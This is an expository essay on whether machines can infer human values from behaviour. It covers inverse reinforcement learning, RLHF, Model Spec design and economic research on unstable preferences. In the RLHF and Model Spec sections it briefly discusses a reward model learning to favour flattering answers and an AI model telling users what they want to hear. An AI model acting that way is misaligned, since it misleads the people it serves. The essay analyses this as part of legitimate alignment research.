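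Even complete knowledge of an agent's algorithm can leave open what the agent values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), Armstrong describes an agent whose whole algorithm is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press a second button. Perhaps the agent always wanted to press the first button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch might change what it enjoys. The agent is too simple to have hidden details that would decide between these interpretations, but that doesn't settle whether one of them could still be true.

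### Learning biases from data

Even if some assumptions are unavoidable, weak ones may be enough for a machine to learn the rest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but still misses the deadline. An observer who wrongly blames hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student can write it again. The team wanted an algorithm that would learn the right bias from data.

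One approach uses a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The network learns to model how a demonstrator plans by training on that demonstrator's choices. The algorithm can then work backwards through the network to find the rewards that best explain a new policy. This approach requires the demonstrator to plan the same way in similar situations.

That assumption alone does not exclude the reversed pair, so the researchers tried adding one of two others. In the first version, the algorithm was given the demonstrator's rewards in 7,000 tasks and had to infer them in 1,000 more. In the second, it was given no rewards for any of 8,000 tasks but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. To build in that assumption, the researchers first trained the network on 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards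 together.

Each task was a random grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. The 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator were an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. The score is the reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Method | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator |
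|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choices | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Network that learns the planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Network that learns the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Network that learns the planner, no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimal choices | 71.9 | 98.1 |

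On average, learning the planner did better than assuming a wrong one. But Shah and colleagues thought the network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit, because an exact calculation scored 98.1 for the optimal demonstrator. The full results are more mixed. The exact calculation beat both successful learning methods on all six noiseless demonstrators, even the biased ones. With noise, it sometimes failed badly, scoring below 9 for the noisy optimal and noisy overconfident demonstrators, and its overall average was lower than that of either learning method.

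The version with no starting assumption is the closest to learning values and mistakes from behaviour alone. It scored 2.6 for every demonstrator, so the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Yet it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves better than the version that started near optimal. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it was right 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.6 percent for the other version.

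Christiano had argued that this would be a basic difficulty. Machine learning normally treats a more accurate model as a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine must identify which parts of their behaviour to discard, so Christiano called the model of mistakes "the main affair". He expected simple error models to be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences and a machine that could outdo human experts would be most useful.

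More recent work has largely overcome the technical problem that limited Shah and colleagues. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. On the same grids, this method scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator.

They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured towards the goal and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards got the object 82 percent of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards. In a simpler reaching task, the method could learn from demonstrators that consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the error followed a rule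 that the network could undo. Such a demonstrator resembles a planner that pursues the opposite of its rewards, and the known rewards allow the network to recognise it.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method does as well as the behaviour allows if it has enough examples, the network is flexible enough to fit them, and the new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples. For the robot arm, they used up to 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with the correct reward. A simulator can supply these labels because a programmer wrote the reward function.

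Researchers could learn how people make mistakes by giving them tasks with known goals, such as the game Lunar Lander, but they would then have to assume that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The other option is to label what people value in ordinary life. If a person booked a café and ate doughnuts, for example, someone would have to watch and record which of the two the person really valued.

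## Do later methods of learning from people drop the assumption?

In the methods described so far, an algorithm learns from a person's ordinary behaviour. Researchers have also designed methods in which people help deliberately, by showing a machine what matters, answering questions or judging the machine's attempts. The training of today's language models developed from the methods that use people's judgements.

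### A game between a teacher and a learner

To encourage teaching, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which the reward depends on a parameter θ. The human sees θ at the start, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. They watch each other act and receive the same reward, so the robot benefits from learning θ and the human from teaching it to the robot.

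In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly more. Someone acting as if alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would then infer that θ is below 0.5, with an average estimate of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. But if the human makes one of each, the robot infers that they like both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. When both players use their best strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly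 0.45 and 0.55), whereas someone acting alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Teaching also helped in a simulated navigation task. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that chose an instructive route visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that had watched instructive routes lost less reward when they later acted by themselves. They lost least when they expected the demonstrator to be moderately random, because perfect behaviour looks the same under many reward functions, so a teacher can't use it to signal the right one.

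The game relaxes the assumption that people act on their values as if nobody were watching. The robot still needs to know the rule that connects θ to the human's actions, and that rule must now account for the human's efforts to teach it. If a person with a θ of 0.49 makes two staples without trying to teach the robot, a robot that assumes the person is teaching will wrongly conclude that θ is below 0.45.

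The game also keeps the fixed reward function, and it requires the human to know what that function is. Plain IRL doesn't require this, since a bee can have a reward function without knowing anything about it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, object that people are usually unaware of some of their preferences. If people could observe their own reward function, they could give it to the machine directly.

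### Taking "money" for an answer

Armstrong accepts that many useful systems can safely assume that people know their own values, but thinks relying completely on this assumption could be disastrous. Suppose an AI asks someone what they really want, they answer "money", and they say yes when the AI asks if they are sure. If people know their reward functions, this person has now stated theirs and turned down a chance to correct it, so the AI starts maximising their money.

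Armstrong proposes instead that people have many partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each one. The models work well in familiar situations, and what someone says they want is a simplification of the model they are using at the time. In his view, their full reward function doesn't exist until some process combines these pieces. If someone said they wanted to be rich, an AI built on this view would ask what they would think of having a fortune they couldn't spend while everyone despised them.

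The two AIs hear the same words but treat them as different amounts of evidence. Suppose each starts with even odds on whether someone wants money for its own sake or for what it brings, and assumes that anyone who wants it for its own sake will say "money". If an AI also assumes that people who want money for what it brings would carelessly say "money" only one time in twenty, two such answers raise the odds to 400 to 1 that this person wants money for its own sake. If it instead assumes that everyone says "money" when asked in passing, the odds stay even and it has to keep asking.

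A designer could therefore fix this example within the cooperative game by giving the robot a more realistic model of how carelessly people answer questions. The robot would then ask about the unspendable fortune too, but it would treat the reply as a report of something the person had known all along. If Armstrong is right, the person may have had no view about unspendable fortunes before being asked, and a better model of careless answers cannot represent that.

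### Why researchers turned to judgements

Leike and colleagues proposed a different method, called reward modelling. A user gives feedback on what an AI agent does, a reward model learns from the feedback, and the agent trains to get a high score from the reward model. The feedback can take many forms, including demonstrations, so IRL counts as one kind of reward modelling.

They objected to using IRL alone because many reward functions fit the same behaviour and because behaviour is a slow way to communicate. Telling a machine that you would like coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days while it watches. They thought that cooperative IRL addressed the slowness but had practical problems. Its designers must supply a prior over reward functions, which may be no easier than writing down the reward, and cannot dictate how users will behave.

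Their own proposal assumes that, for many tasks, people can recognise a good result more easily than they can produce one. An agent that learns from its user's judgements could therefore do better than the user. The user also doesn't have to work out which steps led to a good result, because the agent does that during training.

Leike and colleagues also assume that a machine can learn users' intentions accurately enough, on the grounds that most humans learn this about each other. This hope is reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because a judgement is also behaviour.

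Video games keep a score, so researchers can check a learned reward against it. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained reward models on users' preferences in nine Atari games and compared the learned rewards with the real scores. The two matched well in some games, such as *Beamrider* and *Q\*bert*, and poorly in others, including *Breakout* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Learning from judgements sometimes produced the wrong reward even though the goal was simple and visible on the screen.

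### What a comparison measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies reward modelling to language models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Many crowdworkers pick the better text from each pair they are shown. A reward model learns from their pooled choices to score any text, and the language model then trains to write texts that score highly.

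The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two texts:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley–Terry formula is Boltzmann choice between two options. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann probability of choosing A is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

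If raters prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, the formula gives r(A) − r(B) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, just as it did for the doughnuts. RLHF uses people's choices between answers instead of their eating or driving, but it still explains that behaviour by a fixed reward function and random variation. A systematic mistake therefore distorts the inferred reward in the same way. If a flattering answer wins 80 percent of comparisons because flattery biases people's judgement, the reward model scores it 1.39 higher than the other answer.

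Pooling the raters adds a problem that didn't arise with the lone walker outside the doughnut shop. Suppose 100 people compare A and B. They might all prefer A, with each having a one in five chance of picking B by mistake, or 80 might always prefer A and 20 always prefer B. In both cases, the reward model learns to score A 1.39 higher than B. A language model that always writes A would suit everyone in the first case but only 80 people in the second.

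With three answers, disagreement can also produce patterns that no set of scores fits. Suppose 60 people rank the answers A, B, C, another 20 rank them B, C, A, and the last 20 rank them C, A, B. Then 80 percent prefer A to B and 80 percent prefer B to C. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to those two results would imply that 94 percent prefer A to C (odds of 16 to 1), but only 60 percent do. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs matches none of the results, predicting about 64 percent for A over B, 64 percent for B over C and 76 percent for A over C. The predictions are wrong because the model describes these 100 people as one person with one reward function, not because any of them made a mistake or changed their mind.

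Leike and colleagues avoided this problem by considering one agent and one user, and explicitly left aside the question of whose preferences to learn. Lambert and colleagues trace several other assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields, starting with the idea that human preferences exist and can all be measured. They regard a reward model as something to optimise, not as an accurate picture of human values. They also note that papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related. Researchers who don't make the connection could easily overlook decades of results about what choices can and cannot reveal.

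### What raters disagree about

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines how far people's wishes differ, using a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted to hear unpopular views.

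The 49 percent figure is weak evidence of disagreement, because the answers averaged only 40 words and someone who asked for politeness without mentioning honesty wasn't rejecting honesty. The topics on which people made opposite requests are better evidence. Some wanted an AI that behaves like a human and others objected to that, and people were similarly divided over safety guardrails. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if someone asks. A rater who can only choose between two texts can't express that distinction.

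Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such different wishes, which seems right. They also argue that developers must be failing to identify people's preferences, since models still make things up although so many users want accuracy. This argument is less convincing, because a model might make up facts when it lacked the relevant information, even if its reward function penalised every fabrication.

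The study also tested how well people recognise each other's values. Two people independently read a tenth of the answers and marked which values each answer expressed. Their agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with a human on the same answers was slightly higher, at 0.55. Armstrong hoped to use people's judgements of each other as evidence about their values. The readers in this study agreed only moderately, even though they had a list of definitions and a written statement of what each person wanted.

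One person's ratings may also vary. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert argues that people's preferences constantly drift, and can shift while someone rates a long series of examples. Even the layout of the options on screen can affect the choice. The usual training method does not model these changes and treats every rating as independent. If someone always prefers short answers in the morning and long ones in the evening, and rates the same number of pairs at each time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both kinds of answer the same score, which makes the person look indifferent even though they had a firm preference each time.

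Lambert argues this but gives no measurements of how much ratings drift, so the argument is weaker evidence than the survey. Still, some comparisons seem likely to be unstable. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites the reader to say which poem is better. A rater can't look up the answer, as they could when checking the name of a country's president, and might well choose differently next week.

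### How laboratories train language models now

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, most developers rely heavily on RLHF for this second step but disclose little about the process. Some use direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model but still trains on choices between pairs of answers. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, which replaces many human ratings with an AI's judgements based on written principles. One principle tells the AI to choose the answer least likely to offend a non-western audience, so the AI has to guess what billions of people with different views would find offensive.

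In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found a similar move away from human raters in research. They reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, and so many of the papers used AI judges that the reviewers added a question about whether the researchers had consulted any humans. Most of the papers never defined values and used preferences as a stand-in. The sample exaggerates this somewhat. All the papers date from 2024 or earlier, and each cites at least one of four well-known works, most of which are about learning from human feedback, so a focus on preferences is expected.

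OpenAI also publishes its intentions in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, and explains that no single method can teach all the behaviour in it. It deliberately omits the exact training recipe, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the result depends on a reward fitted to human ratings. It does describe the evaluation, in which a grader model checks whether answers comply with the Spec, using a short rubric for each test. One rubric requires a single haiku and nothing else. Models such as GPT-5 help to write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviews each prompt.

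Written principles supply some of what observation cannot. Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text to the Spec, and the company revises it in response to public feedback. The contributors decide how a model should weigh honesty against other goals, rather than inferring this from ratings. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they are making normative assumptions. OpenAI gives a similar reason for writing the principles down: in ethics, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

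But a model that follows the Spec still has to work out what each user wants. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Much of this inference therefore happens during the conversation, after training.

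OpenAI restricts what a model may infer from a user's behaviour. Under the rules it explained in March, a model can infer from hints that a user prefers a certain tone, but should set aside its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the October version also lets a model take a side on request but not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Someone who responds warmly to flattering half-truths has revealed a preference for them in the economists' sense, but under these rules the model should not act on it.

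The October Spec also addresses the problem in Armstrong's money example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against both optimising for immediate approval and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to new information or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

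A model that followed this advice would not start maximising someone's money after two short answers. But models may not follow it. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and is testing new ways to teach them its values. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, and so give a model little help with hard cases. The advice doesn't depend on the person having a settled preference about the email, because it would be equally good for someone who already knows, deep down, that they don't want to send it and for someone who decides only when the model asks.

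## Do people have settled preferences before they choose?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person's reward function existed before the behaviour it is inferred from. This assumption is wrong for someone who decides what to do about an angry email only when a language model asks, because they had no earlier preference for the model to discover. Economists long made the same assumption about shoppers, and since about 1970 psychologists and economists have tested it in experiments.

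### What consistent choices prove

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that the theory of demand should be based on what people buy, not on satisfactions that nobody can observe. This approach, called revealed preference, requires a shopper's choices to be consistent. If they buy bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B, they must not buy B on another occasion when they could have afforded A.

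Suppose doughnuts cost £2 and coffees £1, and a shopper spends £10 on four doughnuts and two coffees. Two doughnuts and four coffees would have cost only £8, so the shopper seems to prefer the first bundle. The next week the prices swap. The first bundle now costs £8, but the shopper buys the second for £10. If more is always better, no utility function (the economists' counterpart of a reward function) makes both purchases optimal, because each bundle would have to be worth more than the other.

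Sydney Afriat proved the converse in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1967). If a finite list of prices and purchases contains no contradiction of this kind, either between two purchases or around a longer loop, some utility function makes every purchase on the list optimal.

That function describes the purchases, but it need not have caused them. A shopper who always spends half their money on doughnuts and half on coffee will pass the test at any prices. They behave exactly as if they were maximising the number of doughnuts multiplied by the number of coffees, though they may never have compared two bundles. Even random choices can produce some of the familiar patterns. As Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec recall in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of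 a good when its price rose.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF inherit the assumption that people's choices reveal preferences they already have. But finding a reward function that fits someone's choices doesn't show that they had those preferences before choosing, because the log-policy reward, which scores each action by the log of its probability, fits dice rolls as well as it fits human choices.

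Amartya Sen raised a different objection in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). People also act out of commitment and respect for social rules, so their choices may not show what would make them better off. Someone who boycotts their favourite café may still like it. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that some economists go further and suspect that "preference" is mainly a convenient label for a mixture of habits, norms, duties and legal constraints.

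Social rules can also make sensible behaviour look inconsistent. In one of Sen's later examples, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds of taking a particular apple over taking nothing don't depend on what else is in the bowl, so an algorithm that used it would misread the guest. A programmer could fix this by treating "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if every feature of a situation counts as part of the outcome, no outcome ever appears in two situations, and past choices offer little guidance about new ones.

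### When choosing and pricing disagree

If people have settled preferences, different ways of asking about them should give the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of gambles with similar average values. In one pair, the safer gamble offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average.

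In the first experiment, 173 students imagined that they could play these gambles and chose one from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. When they had chosen the safer gamble, they asked more for the long shot 83 percent of the time, and 127 of the 173 did so in every such case. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safer gamble only about 6 percent of the time. The students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent between the gambles.

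Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to how people do the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts with the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little when the odds are poor. Someone choosing between two gambles has no such starting point and pays more attention to the probabilities. Researchers who later tracked people's eye movements found the same difference in where people looked. One of the original participants described having "two different perspectives on the problem".

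An algorithm that modelled the students as a single Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 would infer different values from the two tasks. The students chose the safer gamble 51 percent of the time, which implies that it was worth 0.04 more than the long shot. But they put a higher price on the long shot 88 percent of the time, which implies that the long shot was worth 2.03 more. Given both sets of answers, the algorithm would estimate a difference somewhere in between and treat the rest as noise, even though anyone who knew the task could predict which way the answers would lean. Developers who use RLHF face the same issue when they decide whether raters should compare answers or score them one at a time, because if the two methods rank answers differently, the reward function depends partly on which one they use.

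Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran a version with real money, in which 14 men played the gambles on a roulette wheel after careful instruction and several chances to reconsider. Six of them reversed whenever they could and five did so sometimes. In one transcribed interview, a student had chosen the safer gamble all three times but ended up pricing it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. The experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the gamble he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Of the eleven participants interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more did so after seeing this trick, but two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

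In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals outside the laboratory, among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found a similar pattern in moral judgements, which are closer to what value learning is meant to capture. Across three studies, 500 people compared a more effective treatment with one that was better for patients' quality of life. They gave more weight to effectiveness when they adjusted the treatments to be equally good than when they chose between them or rated them.

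Random slips could produce some reversals even in people with settled preferences. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the safer gamble, and everyone sometimes slips when choosing and sometimes when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that, to fit their data, p × (1 − p) would have to be about 0.27 or more in every experiment. That product cannot exceed 0.25, so slips alone could not explain the results.

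Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reassessed the existing data in *Preference Reversals* and reached a different conclusion. In experiments whose payments gave people a reason to answer truthfully, a model with stable preferences and errors fitted the answers as well as any model could. This supports inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes much the same thing. But errors can cause more reversals in one direction than the other only if people make them more often in one task, so an algorithm would need a separate β for each way of asking. Other economists' estimates offer less support, because how randomly people answered was correlated across methods of asking, but their apparent attitude to risk was not.

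### Prices from a social security number

Ariely and colleagues ran their best-known experiment in a class of 55 business students at MIT. The students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The answers could lead to a real purchase.

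Students with digits in the highest fifth of the class offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. The students seemed to know which products they preferred, but not how much any of them was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness".

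In one experiment, 132 participants sampled an unpleasant noise, which has no market price to remember. Some were first asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. They then named the payment they would need for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, in similar proportions, and the gap between them remained after nine rounds.

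An algorithm would detect nothing wrong in one person's answers. It could fit a reward function that predicted the next price well and correctly ranked a minute of noise as worse than ten seconds. But the amount of money it inferred would make up for a minute of noise would depend on a number someone mentioned at the start, and a machine that has to weigh one good against another needs figures like this.

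People seem to have found the noise about equally unpleasant. In a version with longer noises and higher payments, 90 students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as narrowly missing a bus. Their social security numbers affected the prices they had asked for, but had no detectable effect on the ranking. This suggests that people had a fairly stable view of how unpleasant the noise was, and improvised when they put a dollar price on it.

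The order of the questions mattered too. In another experiment, 44 students said how much they would want to be paid to listen to each of three noises. Before naming a price for each noise, they considered a set payment, which was 10, 50 and then 90 cents for some students and the reverse for others. By the third noise, everyone had considered the same three payments, but those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 asked for 45. A machine that learns by asking questions could therefore influence later answers with its first question. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe eliciting preferences as an intervention in how people form them.

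Later attempts to repeat these experiments found smaller effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated a noise experiment and found a much smaller difference, which was not statistically significant. The original keyboard figures compare groups of about eleven students, so they probably exaggerate how much a random number can change a price. Even a small effect in the same direction, though, would show that people had not settled on some of these prices beforehand.

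### Reasons for a choice they had not made

People can also explain a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 2005). After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

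Participants immediately noticed about one swap in eight, and only about a quarter when suspicions they voiced later are counted. The rest of the time, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected seconds earlier, sometimes mentioning details that only that face had, such as earrings. The researchers named this choice blindness.

In 2012, the same group used a trick questionnaire that reversed people's answers to moral questions. Of the participants, 69 percent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. In a 2014 follow-up with faces, people who had been led by a swap to believe they had chosen a face they originally rejected became more likely to pick that face when they saw the pair again.

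Missing a swap doesn't prove that someone had no preference. They may have had a weak one and forgotten it, or trusted the experimenter more than their own memory. The danger is that a machine will treat people's explanations as independent evidence of what they value. If a rater is asked to justify preferring one answer over another and gives a fluent reason, the machine might assign a higher probability to a reward function that fits that preference, even if the rater would have justified the other answer just as fluently.

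### The part of choice that holds still

Economists have defended the idea of settled preferences by pointing out that people in these experiments face unfamiliar tasks with little at stake. Experience does help in some cases. When people priced gambles in repeated auctions and saw the results, their bids generally agreed with their choices after five rounds. But in an auction for the unpleasant noise, bids drew closer together only within each group of six to eight students, and groups that had started from different numbers stayed apart. Participants earned an average of 59 cents per noise after a high starting number and 8 cents after a low one.

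Paying people also has mixed effects. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave private investors, professional investors and students four standard tasks that measure attitudes to risk. They found no significant difference between participants whose decisions affected their pay and those whose decisions did not. This makes it harder to dismiss unpaid answers as careless, and suggests that money alone does not bring out a truer preference.

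A better defence accepts the inconsistencies and relies on the part of people's choices that remains consistent. Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that this ranking is never circular, and that no other ranking can order more pairs of options without overruling some of the person's choices.

An experiment with coffee mugs illustrates Bernheim and Rangel's rule. The median student who was given a mug would sell it for no less than $7.12, while the median student who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Suppose one person has both valuations, depending on the situation. They would always take the mug over $3 and always take $8 over the mug, so the rule ranks both pairs. It leaves the mug and $5 unranked because their choice depends on whether they already own the mug. An algorithm built on this rule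 would return a partial ranking. A single reward function cannot represent such a ranking because it gives every outcome a number, and any two numbers can be compared.

The rule can leave large gaps in a person's ranking. For the person who books the café from the office and then eats doughnuts, it ranks neither the café nor the doughnuts above the other. Bernheim and Rangel note that in such cases some would trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because they think people only appreciate a reward properly in the moment.

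An economist can close such gaps by setting aside choices that people made while confused or manipulated. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, and warn that people's choices across every conceivable situation might be so inconsistent that choice is "essentially useless as a normative guide". But deciding which choices to set aside requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

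### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this programme, which economists call behavioural welfare economics. One of their examples is a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits a model of choice to the patient's earlier survey answers, including terms for distorted probabilities and an excessive fear of losses. The doctor then removes these distortions and chooses a treatment based on the preferences that remain. This closely resembles inverse reinforcement learning with a biased planner.

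Infante and colleagues argue that the method pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would reason its way to a complete and consistent set of preferences. In the mug experiment, for example, it seems irrational to value a mug at twice as much just because someone has handed it to you, but we can't infer from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

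They illustrate this with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front, and would pay a little extra for the one he takes. If Joe had Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, he would know exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these considerations didn't settle which was better, he could take whichever was in front without breaking any rule of reasoning. His choices would still depend on the display, even though he had no errors left to correct. If being rational required him to rank cake and fruit once and for all, he would have to invent a ranking, and there is no reason to think that the ordinary Joe had it all along.

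Given Joe's record, an algorithm that models his bias would probably infer that he values cake and fruit equally and is biased towards whichever is at the front of the counter. It would predict his choices well. But it would infer equal values because it assumes that he has a ranking of cake and fruit that is separate from the effect of the display.

Infante and colleagues accept that someone who chooses a more expensive tariff for the same electricity has probably made a mistake, because paying less for the same thing is better whatever the person's tastes. Whether cake is better than fruit, however, depends on the person's tastes. Many of the choices that matter for value learning seem more like choosing between cake and fruit than choosing an electricity tariff.

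The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues had criticised, disputed their critique. In their reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the programme they attack. *The econ within or the econ above* defends correcting preferences without assuming the odd psychology of an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. But attitudes can usually fit together in more than one way. Someone could become consistent by valuing the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12 in both situations.

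The statistician Leonard Savage went through this process himself. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble that offered a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate his own rules of rational choice. After redescribing the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, Savage decided that the second preference was an error and reversed it. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Someone else who accepted the same rules could have given up the first preference instead.

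Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. An economist whose model needs consistent preferences can adjust the data to produce them, much as someone mapping unemployment might assign a single home address to a person who has two. The adjusted preferences may be useful, for example to a doctor who has to make a decision for an unconscious patient. But the doctor should not claim that the patient had those exact preferences all along, and a designer whose machine has fitted one reward function to someone's inconsistent choices should not make that claim about that person either.

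## What if a person's values change?

People's choices can also conflict because they made them at different times. Suppose someone eats doughnuts on eight of their first ten walks home and goes to the café on eight of the next ten. They may always have been inclined to like the café better but had never tried it, or they may have lost a sweet tooth they used to have. Or a machine that books their dinners may have kept recommending the café until they came to prefer it.

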